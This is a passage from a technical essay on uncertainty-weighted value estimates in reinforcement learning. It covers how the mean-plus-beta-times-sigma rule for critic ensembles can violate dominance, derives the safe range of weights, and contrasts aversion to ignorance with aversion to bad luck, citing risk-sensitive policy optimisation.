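| 4.9 and 5.1 | 4.99 | 4.99 | 4.90 |
| 3 and 7 | 3.35 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

When the critics nearly agree, the approximation is accurate, but the actual algorithms subtract ten times as much as the utility function would. When the critics disagree widely, the approximation is inaccurate and gives a score below both estimates. Taking the minimum then gives a score closer to the exact answer, but the theorem does not explain why.

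A deeper difficulty is that Nauman and Cygan apply their utility function to value estimates, which are already averages over luck, whereas ordinary expected utility theory applies it to outcomes. This makes their formula a case of the smooth ambiguity model, so justifying it requires accepting a special attitude to ignorance. Suppose a sealed box contains either 0 or 10, with equal credence in each. For a single play, the box offers the same outcomes with the same probabilities as the earlier coin bet, which pays 0 or 10. An expected-utility agent must therefore value them equally, but an agent that subtracts σ penalises only the box.

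They also assume that the mean of the critics is unbiased, so the penalty in their argument cannot be a correction for overestimation.

The Dual Actor-Critic (DAC) agent has an optimistic actor that collects data and a pessimistic one that proposes actions for the training targets. When the optimistic actor did both jobs on 15 tasks, performance fell to 8% of the full agent's with two training updates per step, and to 17% with 16 updates. A single utility function cannot explain why the agent needs both attitudes to the same uncertainty, but the division makes sense if optimism stands in for the value of information and pessimism corrects overestimated targets.

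### When the score contradicts every estimate

Whatever an agent's attitude to uncertainty, it should not prefer an action that every ensemble member rates as no better than the alternative and at least one member rates as worse. This principle is called dominance, and the rule μ + βσ can violate it.

Suppose two critics both value one action at 0, but value another at 0 and 2. The second action's estimates have a mean μ of 1 and a standard deviation σ of 1, so at β = −2 its score, μ + βσ, is −1. The agent therefore prefers the first action, although neither critic rates it higher. An optimistic agent can make the opposite mistake. If the critics instead value the second action at 0 and −2, its μ is −1 and its σ is still 1, so at β = +2 it scores 1 and beats the first action.

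To find the weights that rule this out, consider how the score changes when one member raises its estimate Qᵢ slightly. The rate of change is

1/N + β(Qᵢ − μ) / (Nσ)

This must not be negative, because a higher estimate should not lower the score. The term that can make it negative is largest when one estimate lies far from the mean relative to σ. If one member deviates from the mean by d, the other N − 1 deviations must add up to −d, and their squares add up to at least d²/(N − 1). Therefore

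Nσ² ≥ d² + d²/(N − 1) = d²N/(N − 1)

so d is at most σ√(N − 1). The rate of change can never be negative if β is between −1/√(N − 1) and +1/√(N − 1).

Outside this range, violations are always possible. If one member gives an action a value of 1 and the rest give 0, its score is [1 + β√(N − 1)]/N. This is negative when β is below the lower limit, so the action ranks below one that every member values at 0. If the one member gives −1 instead, the action ranks above the one valued at 0 when β is above the upper limit, which is the corresponding failure for optimists.

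The limit is 1 for two members, 0.5 for five, 0.33 for ten and 0.13 for 64. If the agent uses the sample standard deviation, the limit is 1/√N instead. Taking the minimum of two critics is exactly at the limit. The weight of 0.1 that Chen and colleagues used with ten heads is within it, while OAC's weights of 4.66 and −3.65 with two critics and MSG's weight of −4 with 64 critics are far outside it. If one MSG critic's estimate rises from 0 to 1 while the others stay at 0, the score falls from 0 to −0.48.

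The same limit applies to the maxmin derivation of μ − kσ, because the rate at which μ − kσ changes with each estimate equals the probability that the worst distribution gives to that estimate. At β = −2, the estimates 0 and 2 would need probabilities of 150% and −50%, which is impossible.

One possible defence of a large weight is that the true value may lie outside the range of the estimates, especially if there are only two. If estimates of 0 and 2 represent a normal belief with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the value has a 16% chance of being below 0, and a very cautious agent could reasonably prefer a certain 0. But the other action's estimates of 0 and 0 do not make its value certain, since the critics may make the same mistake. An engineer who wants strong pessimism without violating dominance among the estimates can use the minimum estimate, a low quantile or the exact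 exponential formula.

### Ignorance and luck are different things to dislike

"Pessimistic" can also mean averse to bad luck, and agents that are pessimistic in this sense can behave quite differently. *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) trains such agents without an ensemble or σ. The agent ranks the episodes in each batch by total reward and gives those with low totals more influence on the policy. At the paper's main setting, an episode at the 10th percentile counts about 3.6 times as much as one at the 90th.

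They tested this on six tasks in which simulated robots move among randomly placed obstacles, with five runs each. Pessimistic agents incurred smaller accident penalties than the standard algorithms PPO and TRPO, and earned more total reward net of those penalties. This held in five tasks with the main pessimism setting and in the sixth with a milder one.

In the comparison of weightings, the pessimistic agents also kept their actions more random, which helped them explore. This happens because learning from a good episode narrows the policy around the chosen actions, while learning from a bad one spreads probability from those actions to others. Markowitz and colleagues do not attribute the whole gain to exploration, since another algorithm, FOCOPS, had more random policies but earned less reward. They suggest that the pessimistic agents also improve because they keep working on whatever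 they currently do worst.

Pessimism about value estimates can have the opposite effect, as in the underexploration that Ciosek and colleagues described.

Luck and ignorance also add up differently over time. Suppose an agent must commit to either the coin bet or the sealed box for 100 rounds, and the box pays the same amount every round. The coin bet earns 500 on average with a standard deviation of 50, because good and bad tosses largely cancel out. The box earns either 0 or 1,000. An agent that is averse to risk in its total reward will prefer the coin bet, even if it has no special dislike of ignorance.

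If the agent can switch after each round, it should open the box first. Half the time it then earns 1,000. If the box is empty, it switches to the coin bet and earns an average of 495 over the remaining 99 rounds, only 5 less than if it had bet on the coin from the start. Its expected total is 747.5, compared with 500 for the coin bet alone.
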